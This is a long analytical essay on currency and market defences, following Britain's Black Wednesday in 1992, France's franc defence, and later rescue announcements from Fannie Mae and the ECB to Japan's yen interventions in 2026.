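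On Tuesday 15 September Major's office told reporters that the probability of a realignment was "zero". Every government has to deny that it will devalue until it does. On 28 August the finance ministers had declared that no change in the ERM's rates would be appropriate, and the lira had fallen two weeks later. Traders could therefore learn little from the new denial about whether Britain would hold out, and the denial made even a small, planned devaluation look like a defeat. The pound lost more than 1% that day even though the Bank spent $788 million supporting it, and it closed a third of a pfennig above its floor.

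That evening, news agencies reported that Schlesinger had told the *Handelsblatt* and the *Wall Street Journal* that a wider realignment would have worked better than devaluing the lira alone. The Bank of England rang the Bundesbank, which called the story "unauthorised". Paul Tucker, then a Bank official, remembers asking Schlesinger to correct it. Schlesinger answered that he did not know how to, and later wrote that he could not deny what he had said.

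### The hours of 16 September

The Bank usually bought pounds in secret. On Wednesday morning it bought £325 million openly between 8:00 and 8:30, and another £300 million soon afterwards. At its request the Bundesbank and the Bank of France bought a further £150 million between them with British money, letting the market think the money was their own. The dealers noted "momentary success". The night before, the Treasury and the Bank had set aside £1 billion to defend the pound, which lasted about half an hour according to the podcast's hosts. Traders already knew that the Bank would buy pounds. They doubted that ministers would accept higher interest rates in a recession, and no amount of buying could reassure them about that.

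The Bank normally announced rises in interest rates at 9:45. That morning it made no announcement then, and money-market traders concluded that the authorities were playing for time. By shortly after 10:00, the rates at which banks lent to each other had gone up by about two percentage points. When the Bank announced a rise from 10% to 12% at 11:00, traders were already expecting it, and the delay had shown them how reluctant ministers were to raise rates.

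The rise also added little to the cost of betting against the pound. The French referendum on the Maastricht Treaty, Europe's plan for a single currency, was four days away, and many traders expected a general realignment straight after it. Borrowing pounds for four days costs 0.13% at an annual rate of 12% and 0.16% at 15%. If a devaluation was likely to lower the pound by 10%, the bet was worth making at 15% for anyone who put the chance of a devaluation above one in sixty.

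At 2:15 the Bank announced a second rise, to 15%, to take effect the next day. Selling slowed, but the pound stayed at its floor. Share prices, which normally fall on news of higher interest rates, recovered from the morning's losses and ended the day slightly up, and government bonds rallied too. Investors had worked out that Britain would have to devalue, and that it could then cut rates.

Tucker thinks the Bank should have raised interest rates to 100% in one step and without warning, and to 200% if that failed. Borrowing pounds for four days at those annual rates would cost 1.1% or 2.2%, enough to deter traders who put the chance of a 10% devaluation below about 11% or 22%. By that afternoon, few traders can have thought the chance was that low. The Bank's purchases had also taken so many pounds out of the banking system that overnight loans for Thursday already cost 100%, and the pound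 had not moved. This is only weak evidence against Tucker, because most sellers had presumably borrowed earlier at lower rates. Neil Collins, a host of the podcast, thinks such rates would have delayed devaluation by a day or two and done enormous damage to the economy. Sweden raised its rate to 500% the same day, which delayed its devaluation by two months.

At some point in the day Eddie George, the senior Bank official in charge of its market operations, said the defence would not work and had to stop. The Bank advised the government to leave the ERM but kept buying pounds. Major had called in three senior ministers to share the decision. They met in Admiralty House, where they had so little information about the markets that they went looking for a transistor radio. Britain also asked its partners to suspend the whole ERM temporarily, but France opposed this because its own vote was so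 soon. The Bank stopped buying at about 4:00, on Lamont's instructions, and at 7:30 Lamont announced that Britain was suspending its membership.

### What the defence cost

Published figures for the defence range from about $4 billion to almost $40 billion, mainly because they measure different things. Naef's figure of just over $22 billion covers only the sales of foreign currency on 16 September. Papers that the Treasury released in 2005 give almost $40 billion for August and September together, according to The Herald. The $28 billion in GlobalCapital's *Old Money* and the podcast's £16 billion (about $30 billion at the time) may include purchases from the days before 16 September.

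All of these are amounts sold. The Bank received pounds in return, so it lost money only to the extent that the pounds were worth less when it bought the foreign currency back. As The Independent reported, Lamont made the same point when the papers came out. If a central bank buys *V* pounds at a rate of *e*₀ marks to the pound and later reverses the trade at *e*₁, it loses

*V*(*e*₀/*e*₁ − 1)

The $22 billion was worth about £12 billion. Buying £12 billion at the floor of DM 2.778 cost the Bank about DM 33.3 billion. At the end of September the pound stood at about DM 2.51, and buying back those marks would have cost £13.3 billion, a loss of £1.3 billion. If the pound had recovered to DM 2.85, the Bank would have made £0.3 billion.

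The Treasury's official estimate of the loss compares the actual reserves at later dates with what they would have been without any intervention. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* puts this at $4.9 billion, or £3.3 billion. The estimate depends on the date chosen. The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) measures the £3.3 billion loss at February 1994, while its *The cost of intervention* (2005) gives $4.19 billion for the period from August 1992 to 1 April 1993. The £4 billion in the headline of The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost pounds 4bn* comes from adding £800 million of reserves that the government lost between April and September.

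Britain kept defending the pound after its net reserves ran out. The Herald reports that its reserves, after subtracting what it owed, fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion. The government hid most of this, partly through currency swaps worth about $12.5 billion, and its published figures showed a fall of only $2 billion. A government with good credit can keep selling borrowed foreign currency, so someone has to decide when to stop.

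The papers released in 2005 include the Treasury's *The ERM Project* (2005), a review of the decision to join and of policy during membership. According to The Independent, the papers suggest that ministers would have done better to withdraw as soon as the crisis broke. By 9:00 the Bank had bought just over £1 billion of the £12 billion it bought that day, so stopping then would have avoided about nine-tenths of the day's loss. It would not have reduced the loss on the previous weeks' purchases, which made up a large part of the two-month total.

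The Independent reported in 1993 that Treasury economists had concluded Britain's recovery was almost entirely due to leaving the ERM. If they were right, a successful defence would have saved the Bank money but prolonged the recession.

### Why France kept its peg

After Britain left, traders turned on the franc. France sold more foreign currency than Britain had and still kept its place in the ERM.

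| | Britain, 16 September | France, 17–25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency sold | Just over $22bn | $35bn |
| Interest rates | Up 2 points, then a further 3 announced but cancelled | Up 2.5 points on 23 September |
| German help | Purchases at the floor, as the rules required | Public statements and open purchases before the franc reached its floor |
| Afterwards | Left the ERM and took a loss | Bought back $35bn in 23 trading days |

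Naef puts the French profit at just over 1 billion francs, or about $215 million. He bases this on purchases of 71.7 billion francs, which at his conversion rate come to about $15 billion, well short of the $35 billion France sold. He also had to assume that every trade happened at the day's closing price. The recovery of the reserves is therefore better established than the size of the profit.

Naef gives much of the credit to political will. The French government wanted a single currency, while Britain had joined the ERM mainly to control inflation. This commitment probably helped France to raise interest rates without Britain's visible hesitation. But political will alone did not keep the franc in its narrow band when traders attacked again in the summer of 1993. Although France was still committed to the single currency, this time the Bundesbank refused to buy francs at its own risk,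 and the ERM's members had to adopt much wider bands.

The referendum result alone does not explain why the selling of francs eased. French voters approved the treaty on 20 September, by about 51% to 49%, but the Bank of England reported heavy pressure on the franc after the vote. The selling eased only after 23 September, when France raised interest rates and Germany openly backed the franc. Because both happened in the same few days, nobody can say how much each contributed. The events of 1993 suggest that German support mattered more, although France's economy may also have been weaker by then.

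France was lucky that the vote traders feared was over within four days of Britain's exit. A "no" might have removed Germany's reason to help. Naef thinks the pressure on the pound might also have receded after a French "yes". This is doubtful, because traders attacked the franc even after the vote, and the pound had less German support than the franc did.

### Did the interview or the economy bring down the pound?

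Naef argues that Britain would not have left the ERM when it did without Schlesinger's remarks. His index of market pressure combines changes in the exchange rate, the gap between British and German interest rates, and the amount of intervention, each measured against its usual variation. Britain's index was 1.5 on the Monday and 2.5 on the Tuesday, both lower than on one day in late August. On the Wednesday it reached about 50, the highest in nearly ten years of daily data for twelve countries. The Bank's dealers had been calm the week before, and Naef found no other event during those few hours that could explain the jump.

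Part of the jump comes from how the index works. While a currency is above its floor, selling pushes down its price, and a fall of 1% adds only a little to the index. Once the currency reaches its floor, the price can hardly fall further, and the central bank has to buy whatever people sell. The index then rises sharply, and each increase in interest rates pushes it higher. A low reading on Tuesday doesn't show that the pound was safe, because the pound was already within a third of a pfennig of its floor.

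Naef also estimated what would have happened without the interview. He fitted a statistical model to the 1992 data, removed the British index after 15 September, and used the model to forecast the index for the next twelve days from the dollar–Deutschmark rate, interest rates and the pressure on four other currencies. It forecast substantial pressure on the pound, but far less than occurred. He is right to urge caution about the result. The model was fitted to months in which the pound did not collapse, so it would probably have forecast no collapse on 16 September whatever the cause. The interview and Britain's exit also affected the pressure on the other currencies, which could have made the forecast too high.

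Those who blame the economy point out that the ERM was already breaking up. Finland had abandoned its peg on 8 September and Italy had devalued on the 13th, both before the interview. Lamont (ConservativeHome, 2012) counts seven other countries that devalued or floated at about the same time as Britain. Eichengreen and Naef also point to the weak dollar. Investors leaving the dollar mostly bought Deutschmarks, so the pound had to rise above $2.00 to keep up with the Deutschmark, which traders thought too high. Schlesinger eventually apologised for the remark, but noted that Soros had already bet on a fall. Naef replies that Soros had talked to Schlesinger by then.

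The interview probably determined when the crisis came. Traders had heard rumours during Tuesday that the Bundesbank wanted a wider realignment, and that evening they all read the same view at the same time, attributed to its president, Schlesinger. But the remark did so much damage only because the pound was expensive, Britain was in recession and Germany had never promised unlimited help. German support was one of the pound's fundamentals, and Schlesinger revealed how weak that support was.

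### Is a defence usually worth trying?

Eichengreen and Rose (2003), in *Does It Pay to Defend against a Speculative Attack?*, compared 92 successful attacks with 184 failed ones from 1960 to 1998. Countries whose pegs fell lost about 3% of national income relative to countries whose pegs held, and the difference lasted about a year. The two groups had looked much the same before the attacks. Eichengreen and Rose name Britain and Sweden among the exceptions, because both soon adopted inflation targets that gave investors a new reason to trust their policies.

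The 92 cases behind these results, which seem to favour fighting, combine governments that devalued at once with governments that fought and lost. An authority deciding whether to start a defence needs separate results for each group. *Economic Costs of Alternative Monetary Policy Responses During Speculative Currency Attacks* (Teimouri and Zietz, 2016) separates them, using data from 73 emerging and developing countries, and finds that letting the currency fall immediately was the least costly response on average. *Defending against speculative attacks* (Erler, Bauer and Herz, 2014) uses the same three outcomes (immediate devaluation, failed defence and successful defence) and concludes that a defence is risky but can be worthwhile. Governments that devalue at once may be those with the least to lose from doing so, so the averages may not apply to a government with large foreign debts.

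An authority can still use the three outcomes to test its own case. Let the cost to the economy be *S* after a successful defence, *I* after an immediate devaluation and *F* after a failed defence, with *S* the smallest and *F* the largest. Defending is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

(*F* − *I*)/(*F* − *S*)

If a successful defence would cost 0% of national income, an immediate devaluation 1% and a failed defence 3%, defending is the better choice only when its chance of success is above two in three. If an immediate devaluation would do less harm than even a successful defence, as the Treasury's 1993 exercise suggests for Britain, defending is the worse choice however likely it is to succeed.

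### A procedure for starting and stopping

Before committing to defend an exchange rate, an authority should ask whether it would choose that rate if it were joining today. Lamont's private answer seems to have been no. The authority should then confirm which measures ministers have agreed to use, including how high interest rates may go and for how long. It should get any partner's promise in writing from the partner itself, including the exceptions. It should also estimate how much traders could sell, as the Treasury did in 1985, and put rough numbers into the formula above. After ministers stopped the buying on Black Wednesday, they spent more than three hours working out how to announce it. An authority should therefore prepare its withdrawal announcement beforehand, along with a list of the people who must hear of it first.

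The authority should next agree on the most it is willing to lose, then work out how much currency it can buy within that limit. If ministers will accept a loss of £300 million and expect the pound to fall from DM 2.778 to DM 2.51, they can buy about £2.8 billion. Purchases from earlier weeks count towards the total. The limit has to stay secret, because traders who knew it could work out how much they needed to sell. The £1 billion fighting fund was not a limit of this kind, since nobody had decided what would happen when it ran out.

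When purchases reach the limit, they should stop unless ministers approve a new limit. The official running the operation should be able to stop them earlier if the defence is clearly failing, and ministers would then have to decide within, say, half an hour whether to resume. Ministers would still make the final decision, but the defence could no longer continue just because they were undecided. Under the ERM's rules, stopping purchases when sterling was at its floor meant suspending membership, so ministers would have had to accept that possibility in advance.

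A strict limit could also end a defence that was about to succeed. France spent more than Britain, and a limit based on Britain's losses might have ended the French defence too early. Ministers should therefore be able to raise the limit if something important has changed since they set it. By 23 September France had a favourable vote and open German support, whereas at 11:00 on the 16th Britain had only a rise in interest rates that traders already expected. Two cases are not enough to show exactly which changes should justify raising the limit.

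Several signs suggest that a defence is only giving attackers a good price at which to sell:

- The currency stays on its floor after a measure that should have lifted it.
- Shares and government bonds rise on news of higher interest rates, because investors expect the peg to fall.
- Partners buy only when the rules oblige them to, or only with the defender's money.
- The officials doing the buying advise ministers to stop.

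By mid-afternoon on 16 September Britain had all four. Slower selling is harder to interpret. The Bank had to buy fewer pounds after it announced the rise to 15%, which might have meant that higher rates were starting to work, or that traders had already sold most of the pounds they could borrow. To tell which, officials needed to know whether traders were buying pounds back to close their bets, which would have lifted the pound off its floor.

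## Announcing a rescue to people who will trade on it

An authority that has decided to support a currency, a bond market or a company must also decide how much to tell people. It can promise to buy or lend as much as it takes, or promise a stated amount. It can hint that it may act but not say when or how much, which central bankers call constructive ambiguity. Or it can act without warning and publish the details later.

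Traders will act on whatever they hear, often before the authority has spent anything. This can help the authority. Someone who buys a bond because the central bank is about to buy it pushes up the price, which is usually what the central bank wants. It becomes a problem when traders can profit from the support running out, or when the authority itself wants to buy cheaply.

### Why a larger promise can cost less

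Suppose a company has $100 billion of bonds outstanding. They are worth 100 cents on the dollar if lenders keep renewing its loans, and 60 cents if lenders panic and the company has to sell its assets in a hurry. The government promises to buy the bonds at 95 cents. Traders then decide whether to sell the bonds short, and the government buys whatever they offer at that price, up to its limit, if it has one.

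If traders believe there is no limit to the government's support, they know the panic can't happen. Anyone who sells short at 95 cents will have to buy back at 100 and lose 5 cents, so nobody sells and the government spends nothing.

Now suppose the government will buy only $80 billion of bonds. If traders sell more than that, the price falls to 60 cents, and those who sold to the government gain 35 cents. Selling risks 5 cents to gain 35, so it is worthwhile if the chance of exhausting the limit is better than one in eight. If traders can sell $100 billion of bonds and all expect an attack, the government buys $80 billion at 95 cents and loses $28 billion, but if none of them expects an attack, none happens.

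When traders have slightly different estimates of how much the government will really buy, the earlier formula for the attack threshold gives a single answer. With $100 billion of possible sales and a break-even chance of one in eight, traders attack any limit below 100 × (1 − 1/8), or $87.5 billion. The threshold falls to about $86.7 billion if we account for late sellers who find the money gone. Promising $80 billion therefore costs the government $28 billion because traders attack, but it could avoid that cost by promising $90 billion.

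An unlimited promise costs the government nothing only if traders believe it and the bonds are worth at least the promised price once the panic is over. If the company has made so many bad loans that its bonds are worth 80 cents whatever lenders do, every holder will sell at 95 cents and the government will lose $15 billion, with no cap on its purchases to limit the loss.

### What an intervention reveals

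Traders also learn something about an authority from any measure it chooses. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) added this effect to Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks. In this version, the central bank knows how strong its position is and can make attacks more expensive, at a cost to itself. Traders see what it has done and then decide whether to attack.

Here θ is the largest share of traders whose attack the central bank can withstand, and *r* is the cost of attacking, as a share of the payoff from a successful attack. The central bank values the peg at θ minus the share of traders who attack, and it loses *C*(*r*) when it raises *r* above its normal level.

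A very weak central bank does not raise *r*, because a convincing defence would cost more than the peg is worth to it, and neither does a very strong one, because few traders would attack it anyway. Traders who see a central bank raise *r* can therefore infer that it is somewhere in between, strong enough to want to keep the peg but worried about an attack. They can treat this as a reason to stop attacking, or ignore it and carry on, and either response makes sense for each trader if the others respond in the same way.

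In an invented example, *r* is normally 0.1, and each extra 0.1 costs the central bank 0.2. Traders' estimates of θ can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The outcome depends on what traders find convincing.

| How traders respond to a defence | The peg survives if θ is at least | The central bank pays for a defence if θ is |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0.90 | Never |
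| They back off if *r* reaches 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| They back off only if *r* reaches 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.67 |

A central bank with a θ of 0.3 keeps its peg if traders are satisfied with an *r* of 0.2. It loses the peg in the other two cases, although its economy and reserves are the same in all three. If traders are waiting for 0.4, raising *r* to 0.3 achieves nothing. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the central bank can defend the peg only in the way traders expect, and sometimes can't defend it at all.

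The model doesn't determine which expectation traders will settle on, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular defence will work. *Coordination and Policy Traps*, by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, presents an earlier version of the model and lists some conclusions that hold whatever traders expect. A weaker position never makes a peg safer, and the range in which a central bank defends the peg shrinks as traders become better informed. Halving traders' errors in the example would narrow the range in the middle row to 0.20 to 0.28.

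The trap also disappears if the central bank fixes *r* before it learns how strong it is, because traders then can't infer its strength from *r*. Real authorities rarely manage this, since they usually announce a rescue in response to a problem. An offer of help may be the first sign to depositors that their bank needs it. In later work, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan allow for repeated attacks, so each attack the central bank survives changes what traders expect of the next.

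### A large power with an unclear purpose: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States Congress created the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support mortgage lending. In 2008 they had private shareholders and held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their bonds stated that the government did not back them, but investors assumed that it did. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that this assumption lowered the companies' borrowing rates by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

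By June 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's capital was only about 1% of the mortgage risk they carried, and house prices were falling. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, asked Congress for power to lend to the companies and buy their shares until the end of 2009, with no limit on the amount. The existing credit line, dating from 1971, was $2.25 billion for each company. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-1008*, which records his testimony on 15 July, shows that he had the logic of the two-step example in mind. He told one senator, "If you want to make sure it is used, make it small enough." He told another that someone with a squirt gun in his pocket may have to take it out, but someone who is known to have a bazooka probably won't.

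Paulson was much less definite about how he would use the power, and said he had no immediate plans to do so. When Senator Richard Shelby asked what would trigger it, Paulson replied that setting such limits would be self-defeating. He was asking for unlimited means without making clear when he would act or whom he would protect.

That day Fannie Mae's shares fell by 27% and Freddie Mac's by 26% (Dimsdale 2008). Senator Jim Bunning told Paulson during the hearing that the market had rejected his plan. Paulson answered that the extra interest investors demanded on the companies' debt was holding steady. Both could be right, because a rescue would affect shareholders and bondholders differently. The shares may have fallen because investors took the promise of a rescue seriously. Kiplinger's *The Fannie & Freddie Saga Is Far From Over* suggested that investors might well believe the government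 would step in, and fear that it would wipe out the shareholders when it did.

Congress granted the power in a law that the president signed on 30 July. On 7 September the government announced that it had taken control of both companies. The Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion, or about 3.4 cents for each dollar of mortgage risk they had carried in June. Uncertainty about the rescue may have added to the losses, but most of them came from mortgage defaults, which no announcement could have prevented.

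Bill Gross's investment firm, Pimco, had prepared for the rescue. In May, two months before Paulson's request, *Pimco Bets The Farm On Mortgage Debt* (McIntyre, 2008) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Gross was buying mortgage debt because he relied on the implicit guarantee. His main fund managed $130 billion. *How Pimco won the Global Financial Crisis* (Axios, 2022) reports that he held 60% in Fannie and Freddie securities, and that Pimco's leaders spent 2008 arguing on television and elsewhere for the government to support the companies' debt. HousingWire cited a newspaper estimate that the fund made $1.7 billion in the day after the takeover.

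That estimate is plausible. Frame and colleagues show that on the first trading day, the extra interest investors demanded fell by about 0.3 percentage points on Fannie Mae's five-year debt and 0.5 points on mortgage securities. A fall of half a point adds roughly 2% to the price of a bond with five years to run, and 2% of $78 billion is about $1.6 billion. Shareholders paid for part of the rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shares soon sold for less than $1, down from about $60 a year earlier.

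Pimco's bet did the government no obvious harm, since a fund that buys a company's bonds makes it easier for the company to borrow. Its advice was more troubling, because Pimco was asking for a decision that would make it richer. Frame and colleagues also repeat a story from Paulson's memoirs about a real adversary, in which Russian officials approached China about jointly selling Fannie and Freddie securities to force Washington to support the companies openly. Foreign governments and central banks held almost $1 trillion of these securities, so such a sale would have severely tested Washington's limited promise.

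The takeover did keep mortgage lending going. Mortgage rates fell by about 0.4 percentage points within a week. The companies' borrowing costs rose again that autumn, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They came down after the Federal Reserve announced on 25 November that it would buy up to $600 billion of the companies' debt and mortgage securities.

### Europe's unused promise

In the summer of 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro, and demanded high interest rates to cover the risk. Spain's ten-year borrowing rate passed 7.5% in late July. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the ECB published the terms. It would buy government bonds with one to three years left to run, with no preset limit, but only if the country that issued them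 had accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme.

The ECB never bought a bond under this scheme. By the end of the year Spain was paying a little over 5% to borrow. Draghi's remark helped bring down bond yields across Europe, as did plans for a permanent rescue fund and joint supervision of banks. Simon Business School's *Promises Policy*, by a co-author of a study of such promises, attributes the fall to the remark alone.

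Under an earlier scheme, which began in May 2010, the ECB had bought about €220 billion of troubled countries' bonds while insisting that the purchases were temporary and limited. Rates fell each time it bought heavily, then rose again. When Greece restructured its debt in March 2012, the ECB's bonds escaped the losses, so private holders lost more. Investors could reasonably conclude that each bond the ECB bought made their own bonds riskier. Under the new scheme, the ECB promised to accept the same treatment as other creditors.

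Spanish and Italian banks gained a great deal because they had borrowed cheaply from the ECB over the previous winter and bought large amounts of their own governments' bonds, which now rose in price. Anyone who had sold the bonds short lost money. The banks could have bought them without foreseeing Draghi's promise, since the bonds paid well and local regulators and governments were happy for banks to hold them.

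The promise worked despite good reasons to doubt it. The Bundesbank's president opposed it, and critics challenged it in the German and European courts. Britain's denials in September 1992 had depended on foreign reserves, but the ECB can create the euros it needs to buy bonds in euros, so traders could not hope to exhaust its funds. They could only bet that politicians or judges would stop the ECB, and the European Union's highest court ruled in its favour in 2015.

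### Prices that rose before the Federal Reserve bought anything

On 23 March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading and investors selling even safe corporate bonds, the Federal Reserve announced that it would start buying them. It made its first purchases, of funds that hold such bonds, on 12 May, and bought less than $15 billion in total. Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2023), in *Whatever It Takes?*, estimate that the announcement immediately raised the value of corporate bonds by between $500 billion and $1 trillion.

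Haddad and colleagues think traders were mostly responding to purchases they expected the Fed to make if things got worse, and they set this out in a model with two dates. Another possible explanation is that each dollar of purchases had an enormous effect.

Suppose a bond has an 80% chance of being worth 100 at the later date and a 20% chance of being worth 70 because the crisis has deepened. Its price today is 94. The central bank announces $10 billion of purchases, enough to raise the price by 1% in either case. Traders also expect it to buy another $100 billion if the crisis deepens, which would raise the lower price by a further 10%, or 7. Today's price then rises to about 96.3. The announced purchases add 0.9, and the purchases traders expect add 1.4. If the crisis eases, the central bank spends only $10 billion. Anyone who attributes the whole rise to that $10 billion will estimate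 its effect at two and a half times the true size.

To separate the two effects, Haddad and colleagues used options on a fund of corporate bonds. Some options pay only if the price falls below a stated level and others only if it rises above one, so their prices show what traders expect in bad and good outcomes separately. The change in these prices after the announcement implied that traders expected the Fed's support to raise bond prices by 35% if they would otherwise have fallen by 30%, but by only 1% if they would have gained 10% anyway. At least half of the recovery came from the extra support expected in bad outcomes. In the published version, Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025) estimate that traders expected five times as much support if conditions worsened as in the middling case.

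This method measures changes in price, and converting them into amounts of money requires a further assumption about how much each dollar of purchases raises prices. If that effect is the same in good times and bad, traders expected the Fed to buy about 30 times as much after a 30% fall as it actually bought. They might have expected less if they thought each dollar would have a larger effect in a panic. But if they had expected only the small purchases that the Fed eventually made, each dollar would have had to add more than $200 to the value of bonds in some outcomes, which Haddad and colleagues reasonably find hard to believe.

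They do not identify who bought before 23 March. After that date, anyone could buy ahead of the Fed, because seven weeks passed before it bought anything. Private buyers provided most of the support the Fed had planned to give, which helped existing bondholders and companies that needed to borrow. Boeing, for example, raised $25 billion from private investors at the end of April and then said it would not need government aid.

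The Fed took on more risk than the low final bill suggests. If the pandemic had gone worse, the Fed would have had to either buy far more bonds, some from companies that might then have failed, or disappoint investors who had bought because of its promise. Traders also seem to have expected the Fed to step in again. Haddad and colleagues found that, even after the programme ended, corporate bonds reacted less than before to signs of danger in the share market.

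### When the authority wants a low price: Greek debt

Greece had the opposite aim. It could not repay its debts in full and wanted to settle them for as little as possible, so investors who bought its bonds early were betting against the policy. In March 2012 Greece asked private investors to exchange roughly €200 billion of bonds for new ones with less than half the face value, and warned that its budget had no money to pay anyone who refused.

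A new law let a large enough majority of bondholders force the exchange on the rest, but it covered only bonds issued under Greek law. Bonds issued under foreign law, mostly English law, had their own rules, and a fund that bought enough of one issue could block the exchange for that issue. Several funds bought such bonds at a deep discount and waited.

One of these bonds fell due on 15 May, when holdouts still owned €435 million of it, and Greece had to decide whether to pay. An election nine days earlier had produced no government. Refusing to pay would have led to lawsuits and perhaps to demands for early repayment of other bonds. Greece paid in full. Press reports named Dart Management, an investment firm in the Cayman Islands, as the main recipient. Greece also kept paying the other holdouts, who had about €6 billion of bonds in all.

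A fund that had paid 40 cents for each euro of such a bond would have made 60 cents. The funds that held out had seen that once nearly everyone else accepted, Greece would find it cheaper to pay them than to carry out its threat. The exchange still worked, in that bondholders exchanged about 97% of the debt and Greece's debt fell by about €100 billion. Greek banks and pension funds took some of the losses.

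Later that year other funds profited from an announcement. In November the euro area's finance ministers said that Greece would buy back some of the new bonds, and that they expected it to pay no more than the closing prices of 23 November. But traders knew that Greece needed a successful buyback to receive its next rescue loans, so they held out for more. In December Greece paid an average of about 34 cents on the euro, several cents more than the ministers had wanted. The American hedge fund Third Point reportedly made $500 million, having bought at about 17 cents a few months earlier. The buyback cut Greece's debt by about €20 billion, but announcing a budget, a deadline and a pressing need had raised the price. A higher price helps an authority trying to support a market, but not one trying to retire its debt cheaply.

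### Japan's surprise purchases of yen

Japan lets the yen float, so it has no official floor to defend. When the yen falls very quickly, the finance ministry sometimes sells dollars to buy yen. It often refuses to say at the time whether it has intervened. It publishes a total at the end of the month and the daily amounts some months later. *Foreign Exchange Intervention Operations* (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2026), for example, gave the daily amounts for 30 April, 4 May and 6 May only on 7 August.

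A simple calculation shows why surprise might work. Traders borrow yen, because interest rates are low in Japan, and invest the money in dollars. Suppose the gap in interest rates is 3% a year, so the trade earns 0.25% a month. An intervention that moves the exchange rate from 162 yen to the dollar to 157 costs the trader about 3%. If there is a one-in-twelve chance of such a move each month, the trade no longer pays on average. If Japan announced the date, traders would close their positions the day before and reopen them at a better price the day after.

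Japan's purchases of yen have moved the market. On 30 July 2026 the dollar fell by nearly 5 yen in about 50 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Japan, U.S. intervened in currency market for 1st time in 15 years* (2026). The yen then weakened again to about 160 per dollar. Its gains have often been temporary, and in 2026 Japan needed much larger purchases than before.

| Period | Yen bought | What the dollar cost afterwards |
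|---|---|---|
| September–October 2022 | ¥9.2 trillion | About 127 yen in January 2023, down from almost 152 |
| April–May 2024 | ¥9.8 trillion | More than 160 yen again by late June |
| July 2024 | ¥5.5 trillion | About 140 yen in September |
| April–May 2026 | ¥11.7 trillion | 163.99 yen on 23 July |
| 30 July–3 August 2026 | ¥15.4 trillion | 152 yen on 8 September, 160.90 on 1 December |

The yen's lasting recoveries came when interest rates moved in Japan's favour. In November 2022 American inflation slowed and traders expected smaller American rate rises. In July 2024 the Bank of Japan raised its own rate, and the American economy soon looked weaker. In 2026 the gap between American and Japanese rates stayed wide. BNN Bloomberg's *Japan spent record $96.5 billion to support yen over past month* (2026) reports that the Bank of Japan's slow pace of rate rises encouraged investors to keep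 borrowing yen. A trader who expects the gap to last can use an intervention to sell yen at a better price.

Japan's interventions in 2022 come closest to a test of secrecy. Japan confirmed its purchase of yen on 22 September at once, and within three weeks the yen was weaker than before the purchase. It did not confirm its purchases of 21 and 24 October at the time, and the yen did not return to its October low for about a year. But secrecy may have made no difference, because the October purchases totalled more than twice as much and good news on American inflation came soon afterwards.

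Secrecy about an intervention does not keep professionals uninformed for long. Money brokers in Tokyo can estimate its size by the next day from the Bank of Japan's forecasts of banks' deposits. The timing has become easier to guess too. Jiji Press' *Japan Bought Record 6.27 T. Yen in April 30 Intervention* (2026) notes that all three purchases that spring fell around Japan's Golden Week holidays, when fewer people trade and an order of a given size moves the price further. Japan's first purchase of 2024 came at the same time of year. Hedge funds in Hong Kong faced accusations of manipulation in 1998 for also choosing quiet hours to trade.

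Japan combined secrecy with publicity in the summer of 2026. On 31 July the New York Federal Reserve sold euros for yen through two investment banks on behalf of the American government, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tokyo and Washington took joint action to support yen*. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed the joint action on 3 August and threatened more. Figures in Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026) show that Japan bought yen again that day, and the dollar briefly fell to about 155 yen. Traders could not have worked out from Japan's reserves that America had taken part, so announcing it probably helped more than hiding it would have.

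Between purchases, officials relied on warnings. In September Atsushi Mimura, Japan's top currency official, told markets to take a "very clear" message from Tokyo and Washington at face value, according to AsiaOne's *Japan's currency diplomat Mimura urges markets to heed 'very clear' warning* (2026). Xinhua's *Japan finance chief warns of decisive action as yen falls* (2026) reports that on 2 December, with the dollar again above 160 yen, Katayama repeated that Japan was ready for decisive action. The warnings required no spending and may have made some traders cautious, but the yen still lost everything it had gained since early August.

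### When vagueness fails

The usual case for vagueness is that a definite promise gives traders a target and lets lenders stop worrying about risk. An authority that has promised nothing can also let a badly run bank fail, or set terms that fit a crisis nobody foresaw. Japan's experience supports part of this case. Traders never know the timing or size of the next purchase, and the authorities lose no credibility when the yen passes a particular level.

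People who are deciding whether to run need something more definite. In the example at the start of this section, a bondholder could sell at 95 cents or hold a bond worth 100 cents in calm conditions and 60 in a panic. Suppose the government hints that it will probably help, and holders put the chance of a rescue at 80%. If they expect a panic without a rescue, a bond they keep is worth 92 cents on average, so they sell and help cause the panic.

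The same hint does little to make lenders careful beforehand. If the chance of a crisis is 1% a year and lenders would lose 40 cents on the dollar without a rescue, they need an extra 0.4 percentage points of interest to cover the expected loss. If they think a rescue is 80% likely, they need only 0.08 points. The hint therefore gives the borrower four-fifths of the benefit of a full guarantee during the good years, even though it doesn't stop the run.

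Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had operated under this kind of vagueness for decades. They borrowed cheaply because investors expected a rescue, but when the two firms got into trouble, Frame and colleagues report, debt investors increasingly wanted to know whether the government would really protect them. The uncertainty grew when the government let Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008. It had helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March and had just protected Fannie and Freddie's bondholders, and it rescued the insurer AIG a day after Lehman failed. According to Axios, Pimco responded by buying only assets it thought had government protection. Investors who do this take money away from every firm whose status is in doubt, including sound ones.

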